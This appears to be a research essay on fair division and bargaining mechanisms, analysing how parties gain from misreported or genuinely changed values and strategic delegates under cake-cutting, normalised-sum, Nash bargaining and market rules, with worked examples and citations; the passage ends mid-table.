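When two parties are each strictly guaranteed half, *s* is 0 and *g* is at least a sixth. A well-chosen delegate could win roughly that much in the worst case, which seems too much to dismiss. If nobody can gain from a false report, *g* is 0 and the rule can't guarantee every party a positive share. Menon and Larson reached the same conclusion about truthful rules that give each party a single connected piece, as a division of farmland might require.

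Fixed parcels are easier, since splitting each one evenly is truthful and proportional. But Menon and Larson cite a result by James Schummer that, even with fixed parcels, a truthful rule that is always efficient must be a dictatorship, which lets one person take everything they want whatever the other's tastes. A division is efficient if no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off, as when the herder gets the meadow and the forester gets the wood.

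Some researchers respond by asking for less than full truthfulness. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, require only that a lie not improve a party's best or worst possible outcome. A simple proportional procedure meets this standard. With two parties, each marks the point that splits the cake into two pieces it values equally, and the party whose mark is further left takes everything left of that mark. Ortega and Segal-Halevi cite evidence that people manipulate this procedure less often than other proportional ones.

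That protection depends on the parties not knowing each other's values. Suppose A values the cake evenly and B's mark is at 0.8. With its original values, A marks 0.5 and gets half the cake. If A knows where B's mark will be, it can adopt values that put its own mark at 0.79 and get 0.79 of the cake. Guessing would be risky, because if B's mark were actually at 0.7, A would get only the last 0.3. Bu and colleagues propose a similar standard, under which any lie that might help could also leave the liar without a proportional share. Neither standard protects much against manipulation if the parties can inspect each other's values before choosing their own.

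### What truthfulness costs

For all-or-nothing tastes, where truthfulness and fairness are compatible, the remaining loss in total satisfaction is fairly small. In *Incentive Compatible Two Player Cake Cutting*, Maya and Nisan (2012) added up the two parties' satisfaction, scoring a party 1 if it gets everything it wants. They proved that every truthful rule, with or without a lottery, achieves at most about 93 per cent of the highest possible total for some pair of tastes.

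The proof starts with two parties who both want the whole cake, so one of them gets no more than half. Now suppose that party wants only the leftmost 0.732 of the cake. A truthful rule can't give it more than half the cake from that part, because a party that wanted the whole cake could then gain by adopting the narrower taste. It therefore gets at most 0.5/0.732, or about 0.68, of what it wants. If the other party gets the remaining half, the total is about 1.18. The total would be about 1.27 if the first party got everything it wants and the other got the remaining 0.268. The exact limit on the ratio of these totals is $1/(8 - 4\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.93. The two-party rule of Chen and colleagues reaches this limit, so no truthful rule has a better worst case.

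To close that gap, a rule would have to give the narrow party its entire 0.732. A party that wanted the whole cake and expected half of it could then narrow its tastes and raise its share from 0.5 to 0.732, measured by its original values.

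## Rules that add up satisfaction, and what normalising prevents

The most direct way to maximise total satisfaction is to give each part to whoever values it most. On the inherited estate, the herder gets the meadow (worth 30 to the herder and 20 to the forester) and the forester gets the wood (worth 60 to the forester and 10 to the herder). The total is 90, more than any other division produces.

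Suppose all the forester's wants then double in intensity. The meadow is now worth 40 to the forester and the wood 120, so the rule gives the forester both and the herder nothing. By the forester's original values, the forester's share has risen from 60 to 80. More generally, a party that reports the highest numbers for every item gets every item, as Aziz (2019) points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*.

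The forester gives up nothing by doubling, because the wood still matters three times as much as the meadow and the land will serve the same goals. The herder can double in turn and win back the meadow, 60 against 40. The forester can then double again, and this can continue indefinitely because the numbers have no upper limit.

It is hard to say what the doubling consists of. In standard decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's choices, including choices between gambles, and doubling every number changes none of those choices. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone can't show whether Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him. An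 inspector who checked only the forester's choices would therefore find no change.

### Utility monsters

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) used a similar case against utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. A theory that maximises total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Nozick's monsters do have the extra wellbeing, though, while the forester may only have higher satisfaction scores.

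Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software could make such beings real. They use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and describe nine ways to create one. A digital mind might need far fewer resources to stay alive than a human body does, or run fast enough to live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a rule that counted time lived would favour the digital minds by 120 to 1.

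Digital minds might also feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal adds nearly as many. Evolution therefore favoured intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, and an engineer could correct this imbalance in digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful to them.

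A party that wants resources for its original goals gains little by becoming a utility monster, because the monster's claim rests on the wellbeing it gets from using the resources itself. If a principal sent a utility monster as its delegate and then took back the land, the wellbeing that justified the award would never exist. Inflating the utility numbers takes fewer resources and leaves the land free for the party's original goals.

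### Putting everyone on the same scale

Normalising removes the reward for inflation. If a party multiplies all its values by some positive number *c*, the value of everything together is multiplied by *c* as well, so for any share *X*

$$\frac{c\,v_i(X)}{c\,v_i(\text{everything})} = \frac{v_i(X)}{v_i(\text{everything})}$$

The forester's doubled values therefore normalise to the same 0.25 and 0.75 as before, and the herder, who values the meadow at 0.75, keeps it however often the forester doubles. (A rule that maximises the product of the parties' values, as in Nash bargaining, doesn't need this step because doubling one party's values doubles every product.)

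*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave this approach its best-known justification. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, then adds up the results. For a party that cares only about its own share, the worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting everything, so this rescaling matches the normalisation used here.

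The case for equal weights starts from a theorem by John Harsanyi. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, note that a planner could satisfy its condition while almost ignoring people with "bad taste", or while giving extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. Either policy would give parties another reason to change their values.

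Börgers and Choo rule out both policies with two conditions. First, the relative weight of two people may depend only on those two people's preferences. Second, weights must stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. If the planner must also treat everyone alike, all the weights are equal.

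The choice of scale can still create problems. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or removing options that are worse for everyone. Suppose a new possible outcome is that neither heir gets any land and the forester's house burns down. Nobody would choose it, but if the forester rates it at −240, the forester's scale now runs from −240 to 80. The wood then accounts for 60/320, or about 0.19, of the forester's range but still 0.25 of the herder's, so the herder gets the whole estate. A designer can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, with no land at 0 and all the land at 1.

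### Ten regions

Normalising doesn't stop a party from reshaping its values. Suppose A and B divide ten equal regions, and both value every region at 0.1. Every region is tied, so they split the regions evenly, and each party gets a total value of 0.5.

B then stops caring about one region. Its values must still add up to 1, so each of the other nine is now worth 1/9 to it, or about 0.11. That is more than A's 0.1, so B gets all nine and A gets the region B no longer wants. By B's original values, its share has risen in value from 0.5 to 0.9.

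This is an improvement under the rule, because B now has everything it wants and A's satisfaction is 0.1, which raises the total from 1 to 1.1. Measured by the original values, the total is still 1, and the only change is that B has taken four regions from A.

A can reply by dropping two of B's nine regions. The other eight are now worth 0.125 each to A, so A outbids B for all of them, including the one B had dropped. By the original values, A now has 0.8 and B has 0.2.

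A could do even better by spreading its values unevenly. If it values one of B's nine regions at zero, the other eight at 0.12 each, and the region B had dropped at 0.04, it gets nine regions. More generally, a party that knows its rival's valuation can copy it, shift the value of the rival's most valued part onto the rest, and win everything except that part.

This doesn't help the herder, who already has everything except the part the forester values most. It would help if the herder could distinguish between patches of the same wood, because the herder could then give up one small patch and narrowly outbid the forester everywhere else. Similarly, on the ten regions, B could get 99 per cent of the land by losing interest in 1 per cent of it.

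Game theorists call this structure a Colonel Blotto game. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) explains that two players divide fixed budgets among several simultaneous contests. In the classical version, the higher allocation wins each contest, and according to *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024), characterising its equilibrium strategies remains an open problem. Here the budget is the total of 1 that normalising gives each party. This limit prevents either party from outbidding the other everywhere, but a rival who can see how a party has divided its budget can exploit any fixed division.

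Other scales don't solve the problem. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of the parties' utilities, which measures how widely each varies across possible outcomes. Suppose each region is equally likely to go to either party. Rescaling A's and B's original utilities to a variance of 1 makes each region worth about 0.63. If B drops one region, each of the others is worth about 0.67 to it, so B still wins nine. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about combining moral theories, reports that unless one party dictates the outcome, no efficient method of this kind is immune to lying, or therefore to well-chosen delegates.

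### Where the competition can settle

A can protect itself against B by becoming easier to satisfy. Suppose A comes to be fully satisfied by any five regions, so that each of the first five adds 0.2 and any further region adds nothing. If B held more than five regions, A would hold fewer than five, and the rule would give A another region unless each of B's regions added at least 0.2 to B's satisfaction. But more than five regions adding 0.2 each would total more than 1, the top of B's scale. B can therefore get at most five, provided that extra land never becomes more valuable to B as B gets more.

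If both parties adopt these values, each gets five regions, worth 0.5 by its original values. Neither can do better by changing its values again while the other keeps these values, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, proved a much more general result. In his game, each party chooses a utility function to present, the relative utilitarian rule divides the goods according to those functions, and each party judges its share by its true utility. The functions must be increasing and concave, meaning that more is better but each further unit adds no more than the one before. Sobel showed that every division an equal-income market could produce from the true utilities is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of this game. He also gave conditions under which the game has no other equilibrium outcomes, as long as parties don't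 choose their functions at random. (His market includes the restriction that nobody can plan to buy more of a good than exists.)

In an equal-income market for the ten regions, both parties have the same budget and every region costs the same, so each buys five. If the meadow and the wood cost the same, the herder buys the meadow and the forester buys the wood. So if all parties choose well which values to present, they can end up with the division that a market would have given them if they had presented their true values.

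Sobel's result is less reassuring if only one party can change its values or appoint a suitable delegate. A person who values all ten regions equally, and can't learn to be satisfied with five, still loses nine of them to a rival who stops valuing one. The result identifies equilibria but doesn't show that parties will reach them. It also doesn't cover agents whose utility functions aren't concave, such as Tomasik's admirer of large happy brains.

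### When more is at stake for one party

Normalising also removes real differences in how much the parties stand to gain or lose. Suppose two households share a well. One needs the water to drink, and the other wants it for an ornamental pond. If each household values all its litres equally, normalising gives both the same value per litre, so the sum doesn't favour the household that needs drinking water.

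Shulman and Bostrom raise several objections to giving everyone an "equal say" in this way. A digital thermostat might count as much as a complex mind. The method would ignore the strength of feelings, which people ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something. Powerful parties with good alternatives might also refuse to cooperate on terms that gave them the same weight as parties with neither.

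Intuitions about utility monsters also depend on how well off the monster is at the start. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* describes one that begins in massive suffering. Many people who would refuse to make a thriving monster even happier may think this one has a strong claim to be helped. Normalising ignores that claim as well as the thriving monster's.

A defender could reply that a normalised sum measures something other than wellbeing. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that if preferences have a top and a bottom, the only correct way to compare how far two people's preferences are satisfied is to scale each person's from 0 to 1. He reasons that two people at the bottom of their scales both have no satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. But Hausman finds these comparisons ethically implausible and concludes that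 wellbeing can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, thinks Hausman's argument for the 0-to-1 scale fails.

Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options in one decision. Going without a pond may be far from the worst thing a person can imagine. So even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't justify treating the pond and the drinking water as equally important just because the households are dividing nothing else.

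Aziz offers a defence that doesn't require comparing the parties' wellbeing. If a division achieves 90 per cent of the highest possible normalised sum, no other division could make every party more than a ninth better off. This remains true however anyone rescales the parties' values, so even someone who thinks comparisons between people are meaningless can accept it. However, this guarantee only limits waste, so it doesn't rule out giving all the water to the pond, which may waste none.

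Normalising does better when one party's needs are large but limited. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: humans get everything, super-beneficiaries get everything, or humans get 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries get the rest. They estimate that the split would be about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90 per cent as good as the best option for ordinary humans, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous. On normalised scales, the split totals about 1.9, compared with 1 for either extreme. An unnormalised sum of wellbeing would give the super-beneficiaries everything.

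This protection has limits if digital minds are numerous. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online commentary, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for conflating a single mind that outweighs a person with a large population that does so collectively. Normalising caps each mind's satisfaction at 1, but a party that can copy itself can still raise its side's total.

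Giving a needier party more weight is a crude remedy. In the example of the ten regions, which both parties value equally, multiplying B's values by 1.01 would give B all ten. A better approach for the well would be to set aside enough drinking water first and divide the rest by a normalised rule. The amount set aside should depend on something a household can't change just by wanting water more, such as how much its members need to drink. If it depended on how thirsty they felt, households would again be rewarded for wanting water more intensely.

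## Bargaining and market rules when values are verified

A rule that could read minds would catch a household that only pretended to want more water, but it would have no complaint against one that had really come to want more. Suppose a division rule works with verified values, so that false reports are impossible. (Whether anyone could check values reliably in practice is a separate problem.) A party that holds the valuation $v_i$ can no longer claim to hold $v'_i$, but it can still come to hold $v'_i$ and receive the share that the lie would have won. Measured by its original values, the new share compares with the honest one by the ratio

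$$r = \frac{v_i\big(M_i(v'_i, v_{-i})\big)}{v_i\big(M_i(v_i, v_{-i})\big)}$$

So wherever a lie would have benefited a party, a real change also benefits it, provided that *w*, the fraction of the new share's value that still serves the original goal, exceeds 1/*r*. If a lie would have raised the party's satisfaction by a quarter, for example, *w* has to exceed 80 per cent. A delegate who hands over everything has a *w* of 1, so verifying the delegate's values doesn't make delegation less beneficial.

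### Bargaining over one resource

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in 1950. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, each measured from what that party would have if the talks broke down.

Suppose two parties are dividing a stock of grain and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first party's utility equals its fraction of the grain. The second party's utility is the square root of its fraction, which makes it risk-averse: a quarter of the grain for certain is as good to it as an even chance of getting everything. If the second party's fraction is *t*, the Nash rule maximises

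$$(1 - t)\sqrt{t}$$

The product peaks at *t* = 1/3, so the first party gets 2/3 of the grain and the second gets 1/3. Starting from an equal split, shifting 1 per cent of the stock from the second party to the first raises the first party's utility by 2 per cent and lowers the second's by only about 1 per cent, so the product rises.

If the second party's utility also becomes linear, the product is (1 − *t*)*t* and each party gets half. The second party's utility by its original values rises from about 0.58 to about 0.71, so *r* is about 1.22. Normalising would not have prevented this, because both utility functions already run from 0 to 1.

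Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through the same numbers as a negotiation over tariffs between the European Union and a country that wants to join. In terms of grain, the second party's share is:

| | First party linear | First party square-root |
|---|---|---|
| **Second party linear** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Second party square-root** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

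In both columns, the second party does better with linear utility, and in both rows, the first party does. Linear utility is therefore a dominant choice for each party, meaning it is best whatever the rival does.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when parties divide a single good and may present only concave utility functions, each party's dominant choice is the least concave one, a straight line. The result is an equal split. Kannai (1977), in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, had already found that the least concave function is a dominant choice for several goods when everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. Of the concave functions that match a party's ranking, it is the one that makes the party most willing to gamble.

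*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example with two goods. Both parties judge a bundle by multiplying the amounts of the two goods, but one takes the square root of the product and the other the fourth root. The Nash rule gives the fourth-root party a third of each good. If that party switches to the square root, it gets half of each. Its rival can't make a similar switch because its function is already the least concave one.

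These theorems concern misreports, but they also cover real changes and delegates. Becoming less risk-averse is also a change that loses a party little by its original values. The second party still wants grain for the same purposes, so *w* stays close to 1. The change harms it only if it later faces a gamble, such as an offer to stake its half on a 51 per cent chance of getting the whole stock. With linear utility it accepts, because 0.51 is more than 0.5. By its original values, the gamble is worth 0.51, compared with 0.71 for the half it staked and 0.58 for the third it would have had without changing.

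Verification can leave a risk-averse party worse off. If nobody checks the parties' values, both claim to have linear utility and split the grain equally. If someone does check, and the risk-averse party can't change its attitude to risk, that party gets a third of the grain. Verification therefore favours parties that can edit their values.

### Other ways to bargain better

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible utility. In the grain example, the risk-averse party gets 0.38 of the stock, more than the third it gets under the Nash rule. It would still gain by changing its values so that its utility is linear in grain, because it would then get half.

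The egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains in utility without normalising them, so a party wins a larger share by getting less utility from each unit, whereas a rule that adds up satisfaction rewards it for getting more. If two parties have linear utility and one of them comes to get half as much utility from each unit of grain, its share under the egalitarian rule rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

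Under the Nash rule, a party can also gain by changing its values so that it minds a breakdown in negotiations less. Suppose both parties have linear utility, and one of them comes to value walking away as much as getting a fifth of the grain. The rule now maximises (1 − *t*)(*t* − 0.2), which gives that party 0.6 of the grain. Because the parties reach a deal, the change does not harm it unless a later negotiation fails.

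Gómez questions the assumption that parties will stick to concave utilities. Someone who misrepresents their values could claim to love risk, and an agent that can edit its values could actually come to love it. Gómez considers a version of the game in which a coin toss awards everything to one side if the two utility functions don't produce a convex set of outcomes to bargain over. Equal division is then only one of many equilibria. In the example with two goods, the fourth-root party can get anything from a quarter to a half of each good. It will accept a quarter because, by its true values, that is as good as the coin toss.

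### Bargaining over several goods

When parties divide several goods, they can also change which goods they prefer, and then they no longer have a dominant choice. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) proved that some equilibria are still attractive. In his two-party bargaining game, every division that an equal-income market could produce from the true utilities is a Nash equilibrium outcome. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, and it also holds in his later game for relative utilitarianism.

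The parties reach such a division by adopting linear utilities that match the market's prices. Suppose all the goods together cost 1. If the forester values each good at its price, the Nash rule guarantees the forester goods worth at least 0.5, whatever values the herder presents. The herder can then get only bundles that cost 0.5 or less. It could have afforded any of these in the market, so it can do no better than what it would have bought there.

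The meadow and the wood have equal prices, so both heirs would present themselves as indifferent between them. Nothing in their reported values then shows that the herder should get the meadow. Sobel's game solves this by letting each party propose how to break ties, guided by its true values. A herder who has really become indifferent has no reason to ask for the meadow, but an indifferent delegate could still follow an instruction to ask for it. The theorem therefore fits lies and delegates better than it fits real changes of value, although a changed herder might keep just enough of the old preference to settle ties.

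*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) extended Sobel's result to parties who start with their own goods, and to any efficient rule that leaves nobody worse off than before. Kıbrıs also showed that with more than two parties, equilibria in linear utilities always lead to market divisions if everyone prefers having some of every good to lacking any one of them. For goods that everyone enjoys together, such as a nature reserve, even two parties can reach an equilibrium that wastes resources by their true values unless a similar condition holds.

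### A market for two regions

An equal-income market can also divide resources without bargaining, with the parties' values taken as given. Suppose A and B each have a budget of 0.5 to spend on two regions, X and Y. A values X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2, while B values X at 0.6 and Y at 0.4. Unspent money is worthless.

Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, set out the conditions that the prices must meet. The parties must buy everything and spend their whole budgets, and each party must buy only what gives it the most value for money. Because the budgets add up to 1, so do the prices. Both parties value X more, but A values it four times as much as Y and B only one and a half times as much. A therefore spends its whole budget on X, and B buys Y and whatever is left of X. B will buy some of both only if they offer the same value for money:

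$$\frac{0.6}{p_X} = \frac{0.4}{p_Y}$$

The prices must therefore be 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. A's budget of 0.5 buys 5/6 of X, which is worth 0.667 to A. B pays 0.4 for Y and spends its last 0.1 on the remaining sixth of X, for a total value of 0.5.

B's values set the prices because only B buys in both regions. If B's value for X rises to just under 0.8 and its value for Y falls to just over 0.2, the price of X rises and the price of Y falls accordingly. The second column gives the figures the market approaches as B's values approach A's.

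| | B keeps its values | B changes its values |
|---|---|---|
| **Price of X** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Price of Y** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **A buys** | 5/6 of X | 5/8 of X |
| **B buys** | 1/6 of X and all of Y | 3/8 of X and all of Y |
| **Worth to A** | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| **Worth to B by its original values** | 0.5 | 0.625 |

B has raised the price of X, which A wants, and lowered the price of Y, which only B buys. B now pays 0.2 for Y instead of 0.4, which leaves it 0.3 to spend on X. An inspector would find that B really does value X almost four times as much as Y. A can't fall below 0.5, because half the money always buys half of each region.

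Here *r* is 1.25, so B has to keep more than 80 per cent of the value of its new share for its original goal. Whether it does depends on why it now prefers X. Suppose B originally wanted both regions for timber. If it now prefers the timber that grows on X, it will still grow timber everywhere, and its share is worth the full 0.625. If it now prefers X for raising cattle, its part of X produces no timber. Only Y still serves the original goal, and Y is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 B started with. If B had only pretended to prefer X, it would have gained in both cases.

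B also has to avoid raising its value for X too far. If it goes to 0.9, B prefers X more strongly than A does, so it spends its whole budget on X, gets 5/8 of it and loses Y to A. By B's original values, that is worth only 0.375. Without knowing A's values, B would run a serious risk, but if a rule required everyone's values to be verified and published, B would know exactly where to stop.

### When tastes already differ

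A party can manipulate the market even when its rival mostly wants something else. At equal prices, the herder buys the meadow and the forester buys the wood, each worth 0.75 to its buyer. If the herder's values change to almost match the forester's, the meadow's price falls to about 0.25 and the wood's rises to about 0.75. The herder can then buy the meadow and a third of the wood, which together are worth about 0.83 by the herder's original values. The forester's payoff falls to 0.5. Adsul and colleagues give a similar example, in which one buyer's payoff rises from 10 to 11 and the other's falls from 10 to 6.67.

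Adsul and colleagues also studied what happens when every buyer chooses which values to present. If all the buyers present the honest market's prices as their values, they can get their honest payoffs back. This is an equilibrium, but usually one of many. With two buyers, each prefers the equilibrium in which it copies the other's true values and the other stays honest. If the herder and the forester both pursue their preferred equilibrium, each presents the other's values. The market then gives each of them the parcel that the other wanted, which is worth 0.25 to the one who receives it. Adsul and colleagues conclude that buyers in such markets will rarely act on their true utilities.

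Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) proved in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* that, at least when values are additive, strategic behaviour cannot reduce the geometric mean of the parties' true satisfaction at an equilibrium by more than half. For two parties, this mean is the square root of the product that the Nash rule maximises.

An average may not show which parties lose, though, and some parties may be unable or unwilling to act strategically. In *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market*, Velez (2015) studied markets for objects and money in which some parties are strategic and others are always honest. The strategic parties took advantage of the honest ones to get divisions they preferred. The honest parties still had some protection, and usually did better than the most they could have guaranteed themselves.

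### The incentive ratio

A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which misreporting can multiply any party's utility, across all possible situations. A truthful rule has a ratio of 1. For other rules, the ratio is the highest value that *r* can take, so it also limits what a party can gain from a real change of values.

*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) calculates the ratio for maximum Nash welfare, the rule that maximises the product of the parties' utilities. With additive values and equal budgets, this rule produces the same divisions as an equal-income market. It gives each piece to the party that values it most relative to that party's total utility. In the two-region market, A's value for X divided by A's total utility is 0.8/0.667, and the same calculation for B is 0.6/0.5. Both equal 1.2, so A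 and B share X.

The incentive ratio of maximum Nash welfare is 2, even if parties can misreport where the boundaries between pieces lie. The proof starts with the share a party wins by lying. The lie may more than double some parts' value as a fraction of the whole share's value, but those parts must contain less than half the share's true value. The party can therefore give up half the true value, including all of those parts, and keep the rest. Halving its satisfaction doubles its claim to each piece it keeps, so it could have won those pieces honestly if the discarded parts had never existed. Under this rule, adding more cake never makes anyone worse off, so the party must get at least half as much by being honest as it did by lying.

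For changes of value, this means *w* must exceed 1/2. A party that would devote half or more of its new share to new goals can't gain under maximum Nash welfare, whatever values it adopts, as long as its rivals' values stay the same. Likewise, a principal can't gain by sending a delegate who keeps half the winnings.

With only two parties, the limit of 2 is obvious, since each is sure of at least half and can't get more than everything. The result matters more when there are many parties. One party among a hundred is sure of only 1 per cent, but it still can't get more than twice what it would by keeping its values.

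A normalised sum has no such limit. Suppose A values a meadow at 0.02 and a wood at 0.98, while B values them at 0.01 and 0.99. The sum gives A the meadow and B the wood. If A loses all interest in the meadow, it wins the wood, and its satisfaction by its original values rises from 0.02 to 0.98, a factor of 49. A would gain even if it then devoted 90 per cent of its new share to other goals. The equal-income market would have given A 0.5 before it changed its values.

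Bei, Tao and colleagues also show how close parties can come to the limit. With *n* parties, the ratio is at least 2 − 1/*n*, or 1.5 for two. In their two-party example, A values a meadow at 2/3, an orchard at 1/3 and a wood at zero. B values the orchard and the wood at 1/2 each and the meadow at zero. The rule gives A the meadow and B everything else. If A loses almost all interest in the meadow and comes to value the other two parcels about equally, with the orchard slightly ahead, A still gets the meadow because nobody else wants it. But the meadow now adds little to A's satisfaction, so the rule also gives A almost all of the orchard. A's satisfaction rises from 0.667 to nearly 1 by its original values, and B's falls from 1 to about 0.5.

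A delegate could win both parcels and hand them over to its principal. An owner that has really changed its values is in a weaker position. Barely caring about the meadow won it the extra land, but also makes it less likely to use all of its land well. If it neglects the meadow, only the orchard serves its original goal, and the orchard is worth 1/3, half of what the owner had before.

*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) reports proven bounds for other kinds of values in markets where parties start with budgets. The ratio is again 2 when parties need goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. It is about 1.44 when each party spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each good, so a changed party would have to keep at least 69 per cent of its share for its original goal. If parties bring goods to trade instead of receiving budgets, the ratio can be infinite. The example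 for that case depends on a market with several possible sets of prices, in which a party gets a bad set if it is honest and a good set if it lies.

### Buying truthfulness with waste

A designer can remove the remaining reward by withholding part of each share. Bei, Tao and colleagues describe a rule by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel that finds the division with maximum Nash welfare, then reduces each party's share according to how much that party's presence harms the others. For regions with fixed boundaries, this rule is truthful, and every party keeps at least 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of what it would have received under the original division.

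In the two-region market, B would get everything if A were absent but gets only 0.5 with A present. The rule therefore lets A keep half of its share, which leaves A with 0.333. A gets 0.667 instead of 1 because of B, so B keeps two thirds of its share and also ends up with 0.333. If B changes its values as before, it keeps half of a share worth 0.625, or about 0.31, so it no longer gains from the change. But splitting both regions evenly is also truthful, and it would leave both parties better off, with 0.5 each.

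Withholding less leaves some of the reward in place. One intermediate version has an incentive ratio of at most 1.41 and gives every party at least 61 per cent of the share it would get under maximum Nash welfare.

For two parties dividing a cake, Bei, Tao and colleagues found an envy-free rule with a ratio of 4/3 that gives out the whole cake. Each party marks the point that halves the cake by its own values. The party whose mark is further left takes everything to the left of its mark, and the other takes everything to the right of its own. They then divide the piece between the marks so that each gets at least half of it by its own values. Under this rule, changing its values can benefit a party only if it keeps more than three quarters of its new share for its original goal. The worst case is when one party wants only the left half of the cake and its rival values all of it evenly. The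 first party gets three quarters of what it wants, and would get all of it by coming to value the whole cake evenly. Maximum Nash welfare would have given it the entire left half without any change of values.

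## Delegates in bargaining when rivals respond

The limits on what a party can gain, such as the factor of 2 under maximum Nash welfare, hold only while its rivals' values stay the same. In a negotiation, rivals can see whom the party has sent and respond by changing their demands or sending a different delegate of their own. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for a principal's choice of delegate with these reactions in mind.

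Suppose two principals are dividing 100 units of grain, want as much as possible, and get nothing if the talks fail. Each sends a delegate who hands over everything it wins. The first delegate considers a breakdown as good as a deal for $r_1$ units, and the second considers it as good as a deal for $r_2$. If *x* is the first side's share, the Nash rule maximises

$$(x - r_1)(100 - x - r_2)$$

which gives

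$$x = 50 + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2}$$

Each delegate gets its breakdown value, and the two split the rest evenly. If the principals are dividing 100 units and both negotiate in person, both breakdown values are zero and each side gets 50. If the first principal sends a delegate with a breakdown value of 40, that side gets 70. If the second principal then sends a delegate with the same breakdown value, each side gets 50 again. If both delegates have a breakdown value of 60, they need 120 units between them, so they reach no deal and both principals get nothing.

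A principal can create the same incentive with a commission instead of searching for someone who feels this way about failure. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who sets a minimum price for her delegate and pays a commission on anything above it. A grain delegate who earns a tenth of everything above 40 units, and nothing otherwise, bargains as if the breakdown value were 40. That delegate wins 70, keeps 3 and hands over 67. A commission on the whole share would leave the breakdown value at zero, so the delegate would win only 50.

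### How tough the delegate should be

Each extra unit of $r_1$ wins the first principal half a unit until the two breakdown values add up to more than 100. The first principal's best delegate therefore has a breakdown value of $100 - r_2$ (assuming that indifferent delegates make the deal) and wins everything except $r_2$. If the rival negotiates in person, the delegate wins the whole stock. If the rival sends a delegate with a breakdown value of 60, the best delegate has a breakdown value of 40 and wins 40 units.

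Any two breakdown values that add up to 100 form a Nash equilibrium, so the split could be 50-50 or 90-10. A principal who appoints a tough delegate first, and can't recall them, can take most of the grain. In another equilibrium, both delegates insist on everything, and neither principal can gain by sending someone else because the rival's delegate would leave nothing.

In the previous section, linear utility was a party's best choice whatever its rival did. Here, no breakdown value is best against every possible rival delegate, so a principal who doesn't know whom the rival will send should be careful. Suppose the rival's delegate is equally likely to have a breakdown value of 0 or 60. A delegate with a value of 40 wins either 70 or 40, for an average of 55. One with a value of 100 wins either 100 or 0, for an average of 50. Negotiating in person wins either 50 or 20, for an average of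 35.

### Two nations and a public good

In the grain example, delegates either divide the whole stock or waste all of it. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studied a case where delegates always reach a deal but the deal itself may be poor. Two nations each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. If the nations spend $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the public good, a citizen of the first nation has the utility

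$$\theta \ln(1 - x_1) + x_1 + x_2$$

where θ measures how much that citizen cares about the private good. A nation acting alone spends 1 − θ on the public good because it ignores the benefit to its neighbour. If both principals have a θ of 0.2, each nation spends 0.8. If they negotiate in person, each spends 0.9 and both principals are better off.

A negotiated deal requires each nation to spend more on the public good than its principal would spend alone. A delegate who cares more about health care will resist this, so each principal has a reason to send one. How extreme a delegate they choose depends on who decides the nation's spending if the talks fail. Segendorff calls it weak delegation if the principals take the decision back, and strong delegation if the delegates keep it. The results for two principals with a θ of 0.2 are:

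| | Delegate's θ | Each nation's spending on the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No talks** | none sent | 0.80 | 1.278 |
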